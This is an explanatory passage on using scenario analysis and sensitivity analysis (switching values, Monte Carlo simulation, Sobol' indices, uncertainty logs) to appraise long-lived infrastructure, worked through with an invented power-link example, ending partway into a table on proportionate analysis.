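# Scenario analysis alongside sensitivity analysis in long-lived investment decisions

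## Why long-lived investments need two kinds of test

Scenario analysis and sensitivity analysis are two ways to test whether an investment is still worth making if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Governments, utilities and companies use them on roads, reservoirs, power lines and power stations, which require most of their spending at the start and repay it over decades. In sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes the inputs to one model of the project around a central case and measures how the result changes. In scenario analysis, the analyst tests the project against several scenarios, each an internally consistent description of a possible future in which several conditions change together.

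### Net present value and the price of early errors

The usual summary of an investment's worth is its net present value (NPV): the sum of its future benefits minus its costs, each discounted to today. Discounting shrinks later amounts, since money in hand now could earn a return in the meantime. With benefits $B_t$ and costs $C_t$ in year $t$, a discount rate $r$ and a horizon of $T$ years,

$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

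At an illustrative discount rate of 4% a year, a benefit of 100 is worth about 68 today if it arrives in ten years and about 21 if it arrives in forty. If the net present value (NPV), which is the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs, is above zero, the project is worth more than it costs at that rate. Analysts measure the benefits against the do-minimum, the future without the investment, so every NPV depends on assumptions about two futures.

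Discounting reduces the weight of distant benefits, but they can still make up much of an investment's value. With a steady yearly benefit that lasts 40 years, discounted at 4%, about 59% of the present value comes after year ten and 31% after year twenty. Yet the economist Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that the basis for estimating what a railway or a copper mine will yield in ten years "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing".

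Many assets last far longer than 40 years. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012), in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, give a time scale of 30 to 200 years for dams and reservoirs and 20 to 70 years for energy production. They add that infrastructure can shape development beyond its own lifetime, because the economy reorganises around it.

Owners also can't easily reverse a long-lived investment. A shareholder in a toll road can sell the shares, but someone must still own the road. Keynes made the same point about stock markets in general, which make an investment liquid for the individual while it remains fixed for the community. Slow construction adds to the problem because the planners' forecast is already years old when the project opens. Delay also has a direct financial cost, since at a 4% discount rate the same stream of benefits loses 11% of its present value if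 it starts three years late.

The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows how errors in early forecasts can harm a project. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the studies forecasting the tunnel's passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' price reactions. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted, with what the book calls devastating consequences for the project.

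A simpler example of the same problem is a hypothetical power link that would carry electricity between two regions for 40 years. Its backers have to commit the money before they can know who will generate or use electricity for most of that time.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished risk from uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of the number of car accidents in France each year. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. A power link between two regions over a 40-year period is an example, because nobody has records of many links between the same regions over the same period.

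Keynes (1937) drew a similar line in his article *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain and even the weather is only moderately so, but the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead is uncertain. Of such things he wrote, "We simply do not know." Appraising a power link requires estimates of prices and interest rates decades ahead.

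An obvious objection is that people have to decide anyway, and whoever builds the link is in effect betting that the odds are good enough, so they might as well write the odds down. Knight conceded much of this. He thought that for one person facing one isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Keynes observed that practical people behave as if they had added up the prospects, each weighted by its probability, though they have no basis for the calculation.

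The difficulty is greater when many parties must agree to a decision, as they nearly always must for large infrastructure. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) expected each side to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. They borrowed the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and defined it as a state in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. Most later writers have adopted this definition.

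Hallegatte and colleagues compare two climate models' projections of rainfall in Ghana at the end of this century. One projects a 20% increase and the other a 30% decrease. An engineer who averages them will design a reservoir for a 5% decrease, which neither model projects.

Some climate researchers disagree with this reasoning, arguing that if experts decline to give probabilities, non-experts will supply worse ones of their own. Marchau and colleagues report the dispute without settling it. The researchers' argument is strong where experts have evidence to draw on, such as the cost records of similar projects. It is much weaker where experts disagree about how the system works, because a probability taken from a disputed model is open to the same dispute.

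### Four levels of uncertainty

Marchau and colleagues distinguish four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. In *The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, Rohr and Batley match each level to a style of planning. "Predict and provide" means forecasting demand and building to meet it. Under "decide and provide", planners first state their objectives and then look for investments that meet them across a wide range of futures.

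| Level | What planners know about the future | Planning that fits | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | Predict and provide | The best option for that future |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | Predict and provide, using expected values and confidence intervals | The best option on average |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Decide and provide, with stress tests in a small set of scenarios | An option that is robust across the few |
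| 4 | Unknown futures, or too many to list | Decide and provide, with stress tests in many scenarios, and adaptive pathways | An option that is robust across the many |

A robust option performs acceptably in many plausible futures, and an adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of investments whose later steps depend on what happens. Marchau and colleagues illustrate the first three rows with rubbish collection, the choice of a supermarket queue, and an umbrella left in the car in case of rain. They divide level 4 into situations where planners can still put bounds around many plausible futures and situations where planners know only that they don't know what could happen.

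Marchau and colleagues reserve the term "deep uncertainty" for level 4, while Rohr and Batley also apply it to level 3. RAND's definition supports the wider usage, since missing probabilities are enough to meet it, and this report follows that usage from here on. The distinction matters because a planner at level 3 trusts that a handful of futures covers the range that matters. Marchau and colleagues warn that the damage may be large if that range is wrong, and they cite research showing that scenario writers tend to stay close to business as usual.

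The inputs to a real project seldom all belong on one row of the table. The backers of the power link may have decent statistics on what such links cost to build, which is level 2, but no comparable statistics on electricity demand in year 30. These inputs suit different treatments, and an analyst who varies every input by plus or minus 10% hides the difference between them.

### Where scenario planning came from

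Brand (2004), in *Long-term Policy Analysis*, credits scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, while Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, point out that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. The American school came to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, while the French school focused on what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew both traditions but followed neither, and their first requirement was that a scenario be plausible.

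Shell turned to scenarios after becoming disappointed with forecasts. In 1965 it had introduced a planning system, the Unified Planning Machinery, that looked six years ahead. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that six years soon seemed too short, given how long oil projects take to complete. Studies that looked further ahead then suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, a change the forecasting system could not handle. Wack objected that managers come to rely on forecasts because they are often right, as the world often does not change. The forecasts then fail just when a major shift occurs.

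His own first attempt was a failure too. Working for Shell in France, he made four scenarios by combining the possible answers to two questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the French government would liberalise its oil regime. The scenarios led to obvious and conflicting strategies that helped nobody decide anything. Top management responded the same way to a later set for the whole company.

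The planners made progress when they went through the oil-producing countries one by one and worked out what each would want. They calculated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, after which Iran would have good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices instead. Shell tried scenarios experimentally in 1971, extended them in 1972 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil embargo.

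This episode made the method's reputation, but it deserves some caution. Wack ran the team, and Wilkinson and Kupers both used to work for Shell. Even by their account, the practice was nearly shut down at least three times, and top managers largely ignored it in the 1980s. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that it became established only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system. One well-timed success shows that scenarios can prepare managers for a shock, but not how often they do.

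Many others adopted scenario planning in different forms. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sorted these into three main schools in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* to try to clear up the confusion over definitions. RAND returned to the subject with a critique by Lempert and colleagues, who praised scenario planning for getting people to accept that several futures are possible. But they argued that any choice of three or four futures is arbitrary and will miss important ones, and that the method includes no systematic way to compare courses of action. They proposed using computers to generate hundreds to millions of futures and to search for strategies that do reasonably well in most of them.

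The two traditions define "scenario" differently. In the RAND study, a scenario includes both the strategy people choose and the future they face. In infrastructure appraisal, the word generally covers only the future, and analysts test the investment against it.

### What each method is for

Rohr and Batley describe three types of scenario. A predictive scenario forecasts what will happen. Many American energy scenarios of the 1970s were in effect predictive. Their makers projected past relationships towards the year 2000, but the oil shock of 1973 then led to efficiency gains that broke those relationships. A normative scenario sets out how to reach a goal, such as an electricity system without carbon emissions by a set date. An exploratory scenario describes what might happen.

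Only exploratory scenarios are suitable for testing an investment, so "scenario" means an exploratory scenario from here on. A forecast describes only one future. A normative scenario assumes that the policy has succeeded, so a power link that passes a test based on it may still be useless if the policy fails.

An analyst uses sensitivity analysis to learn which inputs matter within a model, and scenario analysis to learn whether the decision would still hold in a different future. For the power link, sensitivity analysis means keeping the model as it is and changing the construction cost, the discount rate and the price difference between the two regions one at a time, to see which moves the NPV most. Scenario analysis might involve a future in which heavy industry has moved next to the cheap power stations. Changing a single input can't represent that future, because demand falls at one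 end and rises at the other, the price difference narrows, and the do-minimum changes too, since the regions now need less exchange with or without the link.

The Channel Tunnel's forecasters could have cut their passenger forecast by a fifth and rerun the model. This sensitivity test would have been a useful precaution, but the size of the cut would have been arbitrary, and the test would not have prompted anyone to think about budget airlines. A scenario with a new competitor would have given a reason for the lower number and suggested that fares would fall at the same time.

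Wack complained that most of the scenarios he saw merely put figures on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, which is a sensitivity test rather than a scenario. True scenarios change many conditions at once, which makes their results hard to explain. If the power link fails in one future, planners still have to vary the inputs separately to find out which of the changed conditions caused the failure.

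## Running the sensitivity analysis and finding its limits

A sensitivity analysis needs a model of the investment, and a simple model of the power link fits on one line. In this invented example, the backers are considering a large link that costs £800m to build. It carries 2 TWh of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a million megawatt-hours), and each megawatt-hour is worth £25 more in the region that receives it than in the region that sends it. The link costs £5m a year to run and lasts 40 years. The discount rate is 3.5%, at which £1 a year for 40 years is worth £21.36 today. With yearly volume $V$, price difference $P$, running cost $R$ and capital cost $C$, the NPV in millions of pounds is

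$$\text{NPV} = 21.36\,(VP - R) - C = 21.36\,(50 - 5) - 800 \approx 161$$

The link is therefore worth £161m more than it costs, provided all the inputs are right. The analyst next needs to find out how wrong the inputs can be before the link is worth less than it costs.

### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest test, the analyst changes one input, reruns the model, returns the input to its central value and moves on to the next. The table shows the results for the link, with each input changed in steps of 10%. The last column gives each input's switching value, the value that brings the NPV to zero.

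| Input | Central value | NPV if 10% worse | NPV if 10% better | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2 TWh a year | £54m | £268m | 1.7 TWh (15% lower) |
| Price difference | £25/MWh | £54m | £268m | £21.2/MWh (15% lower) |
| Capital cost | £800m | £81m | £241m | £961m (20% higher) |
| Running cost | £5m a year | £150m | £172m | £12.5m (151% higher) |

Analysts often draw such results as a tornado chart, with a horizontal bar for each input and the longest at the top. For the link, the bars for volume and price would each be £214m wide, capital cost £160m and running cost only £21m. The backers can see at once that a better estimate of the running cost would hardly be worth paying for.

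None of these tests makes the NPV negative, but that doesn't establish that the link is safe, because nobody gave a reason for choosing 10%. Switching values are more informative because the analyst doesn't have to choose a step. The NPV falls to zero if the link's benefits fall by 15%, its capital cost rises by 20%, or the discount rate rises to about 4.7%. A private investor who wants a return of 6% would therefore not build this link even if every forecast came true.

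A switching value still needs a judgement about how likely the change is, because a 15% margin may be comfortable for a fixed-price construction contract but means little for electricity prices in 30 years' time. The Department for Transport sorts British transport schemes into value-for-money categories by their ratio of benefits to costs. Its appraisal guidance, the *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026), asks analysts to calculate the change in costs or benefits that would move a scheme into another category, and then to rate how likely that change is.

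### Changing several inputs together

The 15% margin also shrinks if volume and price fall together. An 8% fall in both takes the NPV just below zero, although a 10% fall in either one alone leaves it at £54m. Testing one variable at a time can't reveal this, and the department's guidance lists the narrow focus on one dimension of uncertainty among the method's disadvantages.

Adding up the effects of separate changes can misstate their combined effect. Suppose that volume falls by 30%, the price falls by 20% and the capital cost rises by 10%. Adding the three separate effects to the central case gives an NPV of minus £453m, but running the model with all three changes gives minus £389m. The £64m difference comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. When the link carries 30% less electricity, a lower price reduces revenue by less because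 it applies to fewer units.

Here, adding the single effects makes the outcome look worse than it is, but it can also make an outcome look better. Suppose frequent faults on the link cut volume by 30%, while the price difference grows by 20% because the two regions exchange less power. Adding the single effects gives an NPV of plus £54m, but the model gives minus £10m. If the backers relied on the shortcut, they would approve a link that loses money.

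*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the space of possible input combinations one-at-a-time tests explore. If the ranges of three uncertain inputs are scaled to the same length, every combination of values is a point inside a cube. One-at-a-time tests start at the centre of the cube and move straight towards the middle of each face, so they never reach the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills 52% of its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent figure is only 0.25%.

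These percentages overstate how much of the input space one-at-a-time tests explore, because the tests stay on a few straight lines inside the sphere. Coverage is also low when measured by counting combinations. If each input can be low, central or high, four inputs have 81 combinations, of which the tests cover nine. Ten inputs have 59,049 combinations, of which the tests cover 21.

One weakness of the argument is that the unexplored volume might contain nothing surprising. In a linear model, where each input adds a fixed effect regardless of the others, an analyst can work out every corner of the cube from tests along the axes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) accept in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that one-at-a-time tests are adequate for such models. The link's model is not quite linear, because it multiplies volume by price, but it is short enough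 that anyone can calculate any combination.

In larger energy models, varying one input at a time can hide an input's importance. Usher, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Global sensitivity analysis to enhance the transparency and rigour of energy system optimisation modelling*, discuss models that search for the cheapest way to meet a country's demand for energy. At central values, such a model may not build an expensive technology at all, so a small change in that technology's cost has no effect on the result. If demand rises while a competing technology is limited, the model may start building the expensive one. Its cost can then affect the result, which an analyst who varied only one input at a time would have missed.

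To measure how common the problem is, Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. They judged that 42% failed to explore the range of their inputs properly. At least 61% used a nonlinear model, and fewer than one in ten used a clearly linear one. In business, management and accounting, only about a fifth of the papers varied the inputs together.

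Saltelli had earlier given a failure rate of 96% in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). That figure came from searching papers' texts for the names of known methods, which misses authors who use a simple method without naming it. The 42% figure is more reliable because the reviewers read the papers. But it describes the most cited work in each field, and ordinary practice may well be worse.

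### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. The analyst replaces each uncertain input's single value with a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from every distribution, runs the model and records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution that gives the analyst an average, a range and the share of draws in which the project loses money.

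Suppose the link's volume and price can each lie anywhere within 30% of their central values, and its capital and running costs anywhere within 20%. All values in each range are equally likely, and the inputs vary independently. On these invented assumptions, the NPV still averages £161m, but it is negative in about 31% of draws. This result is much more useful to the backers than the single-input tests, which all gave a positive NPV.

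The 31% depends on assumptions the backers may not notice. If volume and price always rise and fall together, about 37% of draws lose money, even though the range of every input stays the same. The Department for Transport therefore advises analysts to use Monte Carlo simulation only when they are confident they know how the inputs vary, both separately and together. The link's backers can't have that confidence about demand and prices decades ahead.

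The shape of each distribution matters too. The department notes that analysts often use a triangular distribution, defined by a low value, a most likely value and a high value. This avoids the extreme values in the tails of a normal distribution, but the department concedes that it suits some inputs poorly. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, calculate that with 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than three standard deviations from its central value. Real inputs are often correlated, which weakens the effect, but an analyst who trims every tail still excludes a quite likely outcome.

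### Finding out which inputs matter

Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the NPV is, but the spread of results alone doesn't show which inputs are responsible. According to Saltelli and colleagues, researchers in medicine and in economics and finance often run a simulation to get the spread and then use one-at-a-time tests to rank the inputs. They could instead use the simulation results they already have, plotting them against each input to see which plots show a clear pattern.

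Variance-based global sensitivity analysis, for which the mathematician Sobol' developed the standard indices, does the same thing with numbers. "Global" means that the analyst varies the inputs together across their whole ranges instead of near one central case. Let $Y$ be the NPV and $X_i$ one of the inputs. The first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate the index for volume, the analyst fixes volume at one value and averages the NPV over all the values of the other inputs, then repeats this for every other value of volume. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the NPV. When the inputs are independent, it gives the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the backers learned the true volume. An index of 1 would mean that volume alone determined the NPV.

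The first-order index leaves out interactions, and an input can matter entirely through them. For example, a contract might oblige the link to send power in one direction, when both that direction and the region with lower prices are still unknown. If all four combinations are equally likely, knowing just one of these inputs doesn't help predict whether the contract makes money. Each input then has a first-order index of zero, although the two together determine the result.

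The total index covers such cases. Writing $X_{\sim i}$ for all the inputs except $X_i$, it is

$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_{\sim i}])}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the backers learned every input except $X_i$. It includes the input's direct effect and every interaction that involves it. If the total index is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix the input at its central value. But the index combines all the interactions, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that it doesn't show the size of any one of them.

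The table below gives the indices for the link, using the same ranges as in the simulation. The last column shows the effect of widening the capital cost range from 20% to 50% either way.

| Input | Range | First-order index | Total index | First-order index with the wider cost range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | ±30% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Price difference | ±30% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Capital cost | ±20% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
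| Running cost | ±20% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With the original ranges, the interaction between volume and price accounts for only about 1% of the variance, yet it was worth £64m in the combined test above. Variance measures the spread of results over the whole range, while interactions have their largest effects when several inputs are far from their central values. Backers who mainly fear a large loss should therefore examine those combinations directly, even when the interaction indices are small.

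Borgonovo and Peccati, in *Uncertainty and Global Sensitivity Analysis in the Evaluation of Investment Projects*, show that the calculation is much easier if an analyst treats NPV as a sum of independent yearly cash flows. There are then no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are equal, and each cash flow's index is its share of the variance after discounting. In their example of an energy project that might end early, the first year's revenue accounts for 77% of the variance, so learning it exactly would reduce the variance by that much. Learning the third year's construction cost would reduce it by less than 5%.

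This shows the investors where to spend their research budget, but independence is a strong assumption. If the power link's customers buy less than expected in year five, they will probably buy less in year six as well. Borgonovo and Peccati's example shows that the indices are only relative. When they doubled the uncertainty in every cash flow, the variance of the NPV quadrupled but all the indices stayed the same. The ranking also changed when they replaced NPV with the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the NPV is zero.

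The main practical obstacle is the number of model runs. Usher and colleagues estimate that variance-based analysis needs $500(k+2)$ runs for $k$ inputs, or 6,000 runs for ten inputs. The Morris method needs about $10(k+1)$ runs, or 110 for ten inputs. It changes one input at a time from many starting points and averages the size of the effects. This shows which inputs matter and whether any interact or have nonlinear effects, but not exactly how they interact.

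If even that takes too long, analysts can train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, on a limited number of runs. But using an emulator doesn't guarantee a global analysis. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) used emulators and still varied one input at a time over its full range, then repeated this with the other inputs fixed at different values. This is a reasonable compromise because an interaction would change the ranking of inputs from one starting point to another, but it can only find interactions near the chosen starting points.

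### Where the ranges come from

Global methods handle interactions well, but their results are only as reliable as the ranges assumed for the inputs. When the range for the link's capital cost widens from 20% to 50%, the cost's sensitivity index rises from 0.11 to 0.43 and it becomes the most important input, even though nothing about the link has changed. Records of similar projects may show which range is right for the capital cost, but the choice between 30% and 60% for the price difference in year 30 is close to arbitrary.

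Sensitivity analysis is also open to manipulation. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that some modellers avoid global methods because the results show too plainly how uncertain the outcome is. A client may not want to hear that a project could make either a large gain or a large loss, and the modeller may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks better. They add that in regulatory disputes, the regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to deter new rules, while regulators tend to play it down.

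One response is sensitivity auditing, which reviews the whole process that produced the numbers as well as the numbers themselves. Saltelli and colleagues describe a seven-point checklist for it, which the European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment recommend. An audit can reveal that someone narrowed a range to please a client, but it can't produce a credible range when the evidence for one doesn't exist.

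Switching values partly avoid the problem, because an analyst can calculate them without any ranges. They also work for combinations of inputs. The link breaks even when its yearly benefits are 15% below the central case, whether the cause is lower volume, lower prices or both. The backers can then argue about whether such a fall is plausible without first agreeing on two probability distributions. A model with dozens of interacting inputs, though, has too many break-even combinations to list. Analysts can instead search the simulation results for the conditions under which the project fails, a method called scenario discovery.

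### What the list of inputs leaves out

Now suppose that most of the link's electricity goes to a single large customer, such as an aluminium smelter, and that the smelter closes after year 15. The link then falls idle, with no benefits or running costs, and its NPV is minus £282m.

None of the tests so far could have produced this result. The model uses the same yearly volume for all 40 years, so it can represent a link that is always less busy than expected but not one that is busy for 15 years and then useless. An analyst could get the same NPV by cutting the link's life to 15 years. But an engineer estimating a range for the cable's life would think about wear and corrosion, and would probably not go as low as 15 years because the cable would still work.

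Supporters of global methods can reply that the analyst could add the year of the smelter's closure to the model as a fifth input and vary it along with the rest. This is good advice, and it can work even for assumptions about a model's structure. Moksnes and Usher (2025), in *The relative importance of uncertain parameters and structural formulation for electricity systems*, used the Morris method to vary 14 inputs to a model of how Kenya and Benin could each extend electricity to everyone. Twelve were ordinary inputs such as demand, fuel prices and the discount rate. The other two were structural choices, namely how many areas the model divided the country into and how many time periods it used for each year.

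These structural choices mattered a good deal, and a study that varied only costs and prices would have missed their effect. Demand and the discount rate had the most influence on total cost in both countries, but in Kenya the number of time periods came third, well ahead of every fuel price. A model with only four periods a year averages away the peaks in demand, so it underestimates the capacity needed to meet them. In Kenya, the number of periods even affected the length of new distribution lines more than the cost of building those lines did.

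So global analysis can test a model's structure as well as its numbers, but only the parts that someone has thought of and turned into inputs. Moksnes and Usher could vary the number of time periods because they already suspected that it mattered. Saltelli and colleagues point out more generally that an analysis does not explore the uncertainty in any assumption outside its inputs. More computing power doesn't help, because even a million draws from the link's four original inputs contain no case in which the smelter closes, and the analyst gets no warning that one is missing.

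Some assumptions are hard to vary even after someone has noticed them. Usher and colleagues list three that are central to the usual energy models: a single decision maker runs the whole system, always chooses the cheapest course, and foresees the future perfectly. Perfect foresight would make the smelter test misleading. If an analyst gave such a model a closure date in year 15, the modelled decision maker would plan for the closure from the start and might not build the link at all. The results would then show no loss, although real backers, who can't foresee the closure, would lose £282m. Researchers have built versions that relax each of these assumptions, but using one means building a different model, which is much more work than changing an input.

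Elder and colleagues report that most energy-system studies that explore uncertainty still vary only the input data. They argue that the most influential uncertainties may be impossible to turn into inputs, and that running a model several hundred times can give the false impression that a study has covered everything. Their example is solar power, which was largely absent from energy models' projections at the turn of the century and is now central to planning. They don't claim that modellers should have foreseen its rise. They recommend that modellers discuss in words what their models can't represent, and limit their conclusions accordingly.

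A sensitivity analysis can at least show the backers where to look for possibilities like the smelter. It has established that the link fails if its benefits fall by 15%, so they can ask people who know the two regions what could cause such a fall. Instead of giving a percentage, those people will probably mention a customer who might leave, a rival link or a new power station at the wrong end of the line.

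## Deciding which uncertainties go into scenarios

After asking around, the backers of the power link have a long list of possible problems. The smelter may close, a rival line may open, the cable may break down more often than expected, and the government may change how it prices electricity. The backers have to sort this list before building scenarios, because they don't have time to build one for each problem and past records cover some of the problems well enough.

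### Keeping an uncertainty log

An uncertainty log is a table that lists the assumptions behind an appraisal and what could make each one wrong. The Department for Transport requires one for British transport schemes. The log must cover national and local uncertainties about demand and costs, as well as errors in the model's parameters. To help analysts draw up a first list, the department interviewed its policy teams and published the uncertainties they mentioned, such as road pricing, an ageing population and new ways of working.

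The *Guide to risk and uncertainty analysis* (2021) from Infrastructure Australia, the Australian government's independent adviser, recommends that project promoters start with the lessons of similar projects. It also calls for promoters to give their evidence for leaving an event out. If the link's backers ignore the smelter because it has signed a long supply contract, a reviewer can then ask to see the contract.

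The log should also record where each uncertainty acts. The department uses a framework by Walker in which outside forces and the decision makers' own policies act on a system, the system produces outcomes, and people place a value on those outcomes. For the link, the smelter's closure is an outside force. The system's response includes how far the link's own flows would narrow the price difference between regions, and the valuation of outcomes includes how much a benefit in year 35 should count today.

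The location of an uncertainty helps the analyst decide what to do next. Uncertainty about an outside force usually calls for new inputs, while doubt about how the system responds may require a different model. More data won't settle a dispute about values. The location also depends on who is deciding. Energy policy is an outside force for the link's backers, but a ministry considering the same link can partly choose that policy.

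### Choosing a range, a distribution or a scenario

Each entry in the log then needs a treatment. If there are records of many similar cases, the analyst can use a probability distribution. If there are no such records, but people can agree on limits and the input can change without altering much else, a range and a sensitivity test are enough. An uncertainty needs its own scenario when nobody can defend a range or a probability for it, or when it would change many inputs at once. Part of the link's log might look like this (the entries are invented):

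| Uncertainty | Where it acts | What the backers know | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and temperature each year | Outside forces | Decades of weather records | Distribution |
| Construction cost | Outside forces | Costs of similar links | Distribution |
| Cable faults | System's response | Fault records for similar cables | Distribution |
| Effect of the link on the price difference | System's response | Rough limits, but no agreed probabilities | Range |
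| Closure of the smelter | Outside forces | No basis for a probability | Scenario |
| New rules for pricing electricity | Outside forces | Depends on future governments | Scenario |
| Discount rate | Value of outcomes | A policy choice on which experts differ | Fixed value or range |

Specialists disagree about whether to vary the discount rate, the last row of the table. Infrastructure Australia recommends testing rates of 4% and 10% around a central 7%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, recommends that British appraisals not vary the rate. A fixed rate stops promoters from picking one that suits their project, but it also hides how far the result depends on a judgement about the value of the future.

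One subject often contains several kinds of uncertainty, so analysts can't sort uncertainties by subject. Infrastructure Australia gives the example of a tunnel under old industrial land. Builders have removed contaminated soil often enough to estimate what it will cost, so that cost is a risk. But regulators might decide that one of the contaminants is more toxic than they thought, and nobody can put a reliable probability on that. Infrastructure Australia suggests looking for early signs of such a change and, if there are any, testing the project in scenarios with stricter rules.

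Further research may turn an uncertainty into a risk with usable probabilities. Infrastructure Australia thinks such research is usually worth paying for when the uncertainty has a large effect on the project.

Dent, French and Zachary propose a stricter version of the sorting rule in *Decision making for future energy systems*, a report to the British energy regulator Ofgem. They want analysts to define each scenario in enough detail to assign a probability to every uncertainty left within it. For an uncertainty they can't quantify, analysts would create a separate scenario for each possibility. For the link, the smelter would stay in one scenario and close in another. Within each, the analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation of the weather, cable faults and construction cost.

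Dent and colleagues argue that the analysis will almost certainly become intractable if unquantified uncertainties remain both within and between scenarios. Timing is part of the problem. If the backers could wait a year for more information, they would have to compare the cost of building now with the expected cost of waiting, which they can't calculate without probabilities.

The main difficulty with the rule is the number of scenarios. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. Dent and colleagues accept that long-term planning needs many more scenarios than the four Ofgem was relying on, but they would analyse only some in detail. They would sketch the extreme ones roughly, perhaps without numbers.

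The rule also doesn't make clear how to treat an input that has a range but no probabilities, such as the link's effect on prices. Applied strictly, it would require more scenarios for every such input. But the same report recommends plotting how the preferred decision changes as individual parameters vary, which is more practical as long as the rest of the scenario still makes sense.

### Can every uncertainty have a probability?

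The rule assumes that some uncertainties can't be quantified, which many Bayesian statisticians would dispute. For them, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so it doesn't require records of similar cases. An expert who knows the aluminium industry can give the smelter a 20% chance of closing, and revise the figure when there is news. Infrastructure Australia likewise advises promoters to give each scenario a probability where possible, but warns that these figures are subjective and may introduce bias.

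A Bayesian can also work out what a decision to build the link implies about the chance of closure. With only two possible outcomes, an NPV of £161m if the smelter stays open and minus £282m if it closes after year 15, anyone who builds the link for its expected NPV is acting as if the chance of closure is below 36%.

Dent and colleagues are Bayesians and recommend the Bayesian approach to Ofgem, but they object to giving probabilities to scenarios. Probabilities have to be divided among possibilities that don't overlap and that together cover everything, and scenarios rarely meet either condition. The 36% calculation, for example, leaves out the possibility that the smelter closes in year 8 or halves its output in year 25. They point out that in 1990 hardly anyone imagined what the web would become. A planner at the time could have given a set of scenarios probabilities that added up to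 100% without including that outcome in any of them.

The Bayesian could add a scenario called "anything else" with a probability of 15%. The probabilities would then cover every possible future, but nobody could calculate the link's NPV in an undescribed future, so the Bayesian still couldn't calculate its probability-weighted average NPV.

Dent and colleagues also think it can be inappropriate to quantify some uncertainties because doing so means second-guessing government policy. This is a good reason for a regulator not to publish odds on what ministers will do, but a private investor can still estimate them.

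The case against assigning probabilities is strongest for conditions decades ahead. It is weaker for a near-term event with clear outcomes, such as next year's decision on planning permission, where an expert's probability is probably better than none. Even for distant futures, decision makers can weight the scenarios differently to see whether their choice changes.

### How much analysis is proportionate

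The Department for Transport's rule of thumb is that better decisions should be worth more than the analysis costs. Infrastructure Australia turns this into three levels, according to how much the uncertainties could affect the project:

- At a low level, sensitivity analysis may be enough.
- At a moderate level, promoters should usually add scenarios.
- At a high level, they should also use real options analysis, which estimates the value of being able to change the project later.

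The guide illustrates the levels with a transport corridor to a new suburb. At the low level, promoters vary the timing and size of population growth and make small changes to flood frequency. At the moderate level, they consider larger population shocks and a medium climate change scenario. At the high level, they consider sudden disruptions and the worst plausible climate outcomes. According to the guide, one scenario may be enough for an asset that lasts five to ten years, but longer-lived assets need several.

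The Department for Transport's levels depend more on the scheme itself. As a guide, schemes that cost less than £50m have a low impact and those that cost more than £500m have a high impact. The department also considers how long the scheme will last, how much embarrassment a failure would cause and how close the scheme is to the boundary of a value-for-money category. A scheme can count as high impact without meeting every criterion.

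All schemes must at least discuss in words how different national scenarios would affect them. The toolkit's minimum for further analysis depends on both the impact level and the stage of the business case:

| Stage | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
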